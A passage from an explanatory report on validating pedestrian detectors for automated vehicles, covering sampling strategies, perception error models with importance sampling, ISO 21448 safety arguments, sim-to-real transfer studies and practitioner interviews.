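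The limit is also an average, so it can hide a small region where the detector misses every pedestrian. A tenth of a percent of the strip is 0.175 m², or a square with sides of 42 cm. A detector that missed every pedestrian in that square and none elsewhere would still pass the test about 5% of the time. A regular grid of 3,000 positions, 24 cm apart, would always include a position inside such a square, but it gives no comparable guarantee about scattered misses.

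Combining the two works better. The tester divides the strip into 3,000 equal cells and draws one random position in each. The limit of 0.1% still holds, because spreading the draws evenly never raises the chance of overlooking the detector's misses. The tester is also much less likely to overlook a blind region the size of a person.

The draws must be independent. A tester who collects 3,000 frames from 30 simulated drives may have far less evidence than 3,000 independent draws would provide. If the detector finds the pedestrian either throughout a drive or not at all, the test contains only 30 independent results, and the limit is about 10%.

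Neurohr and colleagues caution that the share of passed tests may be adequate for judging comfort but might be a poor measure for a safety goal, since rare combinations of parameters can have critical outcomes. A detector with a miss rate of 0.1% could have isolated misses that a tracker fills in, or it could fail to detect a few pedestrians for seconds.

### Perception error models

A perception error model replaces the detector with a statistical summary of its mistakes. The model takes a few properties of an object, such as its type, its distance and how much of it is hidden, and returns the probability that the detector finds the object. The simulator then decides at random, with that probability, whether the driving software receives the detection. The simulator does not need to render realistic images, and developers can base the summary on real photographs.

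If a detector finds a pedestrian in 98% of the positions within a few centimetres, such a model gives a detection probability of 0.98, regardless of which positions those are. It can handle volatility because, like random sampling, it needs an accurate overall rate but does not need the score to vary smoothly.

In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) built a model of this kind for the detector YOLOv3. They trained it on the detector's results for 37,498 objects in KITTI's real street images, using each object's category, position, rotation and degree of occlusion. Given one detected and one missed object, the model assigned the higher probability of detection to the detected one 77.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model therefore captured some of the factors that determine whether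 YOLOv3 misses an object, but far from all of them.

A braking test in CARLA used the model. One car followed another at 70 km/h, starting 15 m behind, and the car in front braked abruptly at the end of the road. The following car made an emergency stop if it detected the car in front within 10 m. A run counted as a crash if the gap fell below 2 m. The experiment varied the random detections but did not move objects in millimetre steps.

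#### When crashes are too rare to observe

No crash occurred in 10,000 ordinary runs. By the calculation above, this only puts an upper limit of about 0.03% on the crash probability. Innes and Ramamoorthy note that estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within 1% would take about 10 billion runs.

They used importance sampling, which makes misses artificially common and then corrects for it. Suppose the real probability of a miss is 1% and the test uses 50%. Each miss then counts for 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a miss, and a crash that requires two misses counts for 0.02² = 0.0004 of a crash. Their program learned from successive batches of runs to raise the miss probability only when the cars were close enough for a miss to matter.

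| Method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Miss probability fixed at 50% | 100 | 77 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Miss probability fixed at 50% | 1,000 | 748 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned miss probability | 100, after ten batches of 100 for learning | 52 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The learned method is clearly better than the fixed one, which mostly produced crashes that would almost never happen under the original model. With 100 runs, the fixed method's estimate had a standard error of only 18%, but it was lower than the learned method's estimate by a factor of more than 10³². An importance sampler's standard error can be small because its samples miss the most likely way to crash. Nobody knows the true probability in this experiment, so the learned estimate could be too low for the same reason.

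The larger problem is that the error model draws each detection independently, given the object's description. Innes and Ramamoorthy illustrate rare failures with a detector that misses 1% of the time and has to miss 20 frames in a row to cause a crash. With independent misses, the probability of this is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If each miss instead had a 95% chance of being followed by another, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.4%.

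Misses would be correlated in this way if they had a lasting cause that the description omits. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections from the road. If low sun blinded the detector throughout one drive in 10,000, and each of those drives ended in a crash, the crash probability would be at least 10⁻⁴, which is 20 billion times their estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Such estimates are therefore not credible as crash rates, though they are useful for comparing sampling methods.

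The model also leaves out false detections, so it can't reveal unnecessary braking. A developer could represent volatility better by fitting the model to sequences of frames and including, as an input, whether the detector found the object in the previous frame. The model would then reproduce the lengths of gaps in detection as well as the average miss rate.

### Brittleness in a safety argument

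ISO 21448 is the main standard for hazards of this kind. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in the specification or limits in the performance of a system that is working as built. The definition covers a working detector that misses a visible pedestrian, but not a camera with a broken cable.

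Abrecht and colleagues place brittleness at the start of the chain of causes that the standard describes. In their scheme, brittleness is a source of functional insufficiencies. Some condition in the scene triggers the insufficiency and produces a wrong output, which may then lead to hazardous behaviour. For a volatile detector, the chain could run as follows:

1. The network's score changes sharply when the image barely changes.
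2. A pedestrian stands at a position where the score falls below the detection threshold.
3. The pedestrian is missing from the object list for several frames.
4. The planner chooses a path through the pedestrian's position.

Developers can intervene at each link by making the network steadier, lowering the threshold, lengthening the tracker's memory or adding a second sensor. Abrecht and colleagues warn against addressing only the wrong output, because different triggers can cause the same miss and may need different remedies. For example, a longer memory may bridge the gaps when detections flicker, but it can't help if the detector has never found the pedestrian.

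The second link is the hardest to fit into the standard's approach. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, published by ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, states that developers have to show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown, unsafe ones. Triggering conditions are specific conditions of a driving scenario, such as dense fog. Fog is easy to name, test and exclude from the vehicle's operating conditions, but "a pedestrian 20.137 m ahead" is not, particularly if the next version of the network misses pedestrians at other positions.

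A volatile detector thus makes it harder to tell known scenarios from unknown ones. A developer may classify "pedestrian at the kerb, 20 m ahead, in daylight" as known and safe after a few passed tests, even though the detector fails at some positions within that scenario. It makes sense to treat the whole scenario as the unit of evidence and report the detector's miss rate across it and how long the gaps in detection last.

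The ISO standard has separate clauses for verifying sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system. Miss rates and gap lengths belong under sensing, and a test of whether the car still brakes in time belongs under the integrated system. According to *Driving safety forward*, an overview by the British standards body BSI, validation also requires enough coverage of the operating environment to discover unknown triggering conditions. Random draws within each scenario would help provide that coverage.

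No finite test removes all the risk. As Abrecht and colleagues explain, clause 11 of the standard requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in use. Monitoring could reveal volatility with little extra work, because a vehicle can record each time a nearby pedestrian disappears from the object list and returns.

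The Japanese manufacturers' framework follows a United Nations principle and evaluates only accidents that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Once a developer has measured how often a detector flickers, misses at that rate are foreseeable, even though nobody can foresee a miss at one particular millimetre. Excluding them would therefore be hard to justify.

### Whether simulated results transfer to the road

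Even a perfect result in simulation is based on simulated sensor data. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested a small indoor vehicle on a track with obstacles and repeated the tests in simulation. It also tested two intermediate set-ups. In one, the real vehicle drove on simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the researchers inserted virtual objects into the real sensor data.

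They tested a modular system and an end-to-end network. The modular system grouped points from a depth sensor into obstacles and planned a path around them. The end-to-end network steered directly from camera images. Neither used a neural object detector. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the vehicle collided with something or left its lane.

| Test | Real vehicle | Simulation | Real vehicle, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
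|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, obstacles near a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, given the true obstacle positions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | – | – |
| End-to-end network, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

Perception errors caused the modular system's real-world failures. When the researchers bypassed perception and gave the system the true obstacle positions, the failures disappeared, and the average difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The perception errors had not shown up in simulation because the simulator's depth data was too clean.

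Simulation can overestimate failures as well as underestimate them. The end-to-end network failed every simulated run near the bend but none of the real ones, and the reverse happened in the unfamiliar room. A developer therefore can't correct simulated failure rates by adding a fixed safety margin.

The samples are small. If the modular system's true failure rates were equal, a split as uneven as 4 to 0 would occur about 8% of the time. But mixed reality and the real vehicle agreed in all three comparisons, which makes the overall pattern more convincing.

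The study compared ways of testing and did not move obstacles in small steps. Its motion-capture cameras measured a known distance of 240 mm with an average error of 0.4 mm, so a similar system could record where a mannequin actually stood in an experiment that moved it by millimetres.

#### Which image properties matter in both worlds

Simulation could still be useful if the same things made detection difficult in synthetic and real images. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, examined 21 factors that might limit detection, including distance, occlusion, brightness and fog. They trained six networks on more than 200,000 synthetic images, then trained five of them further on 3,500 real images from CityPersons. They then related each factor to the share of pedestrians within 50 m that the networks detected.

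Occlusion, contrast and entropy (roughly, how much detail the pedestrian's image contains) correlated similarly with detection in both datasets. The correlations differed more for the pedestrian's brightness, the difference in contrast between pedestrian and background, and edge strength.

The differences matter for tests with tiny movements. When a pedestrian moves by a millimetre, the pixels along the outline change, but the degree of occlusion hardly does. Synthetic images may therefore be more reliable for studying how occlusion affects a detector than for studying how the detector responds at an edge, where the renderer also has the most influence.

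This remains an inference, because the study compared different pedestrians in different images and made no controlled changes. The datasets also differed greatly in size and in how often each factor occurred, which could explain some of the differences in correlation. Bayzidi and colleagues recognised this problem and inspected the graphs as well, rather than relying on correlation alone. They judged that a faint outline impairs detection despite its low correlation coefficient.

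#### The same output for different reasons

A developer might validate a simulator by checking that a network gives the same output for a real image and its synthetic counterpart. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that is enough, using 96 real images from KITTI and counterparts produced by ten image generators. Of the three networks tested, one predicted a steering angle, one marked the drivable area and one marked lane lines, so none was an object detector.

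To find out which parts of an image a network relied on, researchers searched for a small alteration that would shift the network's output by a set amount, then mapped the changed pixels. A large difference between the maps for a real image and its synthetic counterpart suggests that the network used different evidence in each.

In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the synthetic image ranked well for appearance and output, but the difference in evidence was large. If ranking well were unrelated to the difference in evidence, 13.5% would be expected by chance. This small excess is less important than how weakly agreement in output correlated with the difference in evidence. The correlations were only +0.22, −0.14 and −0.09 for the three networks, so matching outputs were a poor guide to whether the evidence also matched.

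A control experiment supports the method for the steering network. The researchers trained one copy of the network to use a small patch planted in the corner of the image and another to keep using the road. Both copies matched the original network's output equally well, but the first copy's map was concentrated on the patch.

However, "ranked well" is a relative standard. The outputs in the lane-line example had an agreement score of only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they were hardly the same, but the score counted as high because the average was 0.12. A second method of mapping the evidence also agreed only weakly with the first for steering and lane lines. The finding is strongest as a reason to doubt validation by output alone, and it doesn't establish 14.8% as a general rate of hidden failures.

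A detector's scores on real and synthetic images may match when an object is at one position but differ when it moves to the next. Suppose a network gives a pedestrian a score of 0.8 in both images, but relies on the legs in one and on the contrast with the wall in the other. Moving the pedestrian slightly could then change the two scores differently. A better check of a simulator would move an object along the same short line in the real and simulated scenes and compare the flip rates and score ranges as well as the individual scores.

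### What practitioners report

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems at nine companies in six countries. The practitioners judged a simulator by its purpose. One adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. They considered perception particularly difficult to test in simulation because lighting, shadows and sensor effects are costly to reproduce.

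A system tester in China described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions. The interviewees knew of no generally effective solution. Volatility is one possible cause, as are software timing and faulty hardware. On a test track, where Euro NCAP accepts runs within 5 cm of the planned line, a tester has little chance of restoring the exact position at which a detector failed. Saving the raw sensor data would at least let engineers rerun the detector on the same frames.

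A senior engineer in the UK warned that networks may behave differently after engineers convert and compress them for the vehicle's computer, a problem that affects even well-designed simulations. Compression often means storing a network's weights with fewer digits, which can shift its scores slightly and so change the positions at which a pedestrian's score falls below the threshold. A miss rate measured on the development version therefore may not apply to the version in the car, and engineers should repeat the random draws with that version.

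The nine practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed had ways of adding scenarios, such as collecting road data and generating new cases with AI, but no established method for deciding when coverage was sufficient. They relied on requirements, measurements, accumulated mileage and engineering experience, and some said time and budget also limited how much they tested. Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts and did not inspect the companies' tests, so the interviews can't show how common these practices are.
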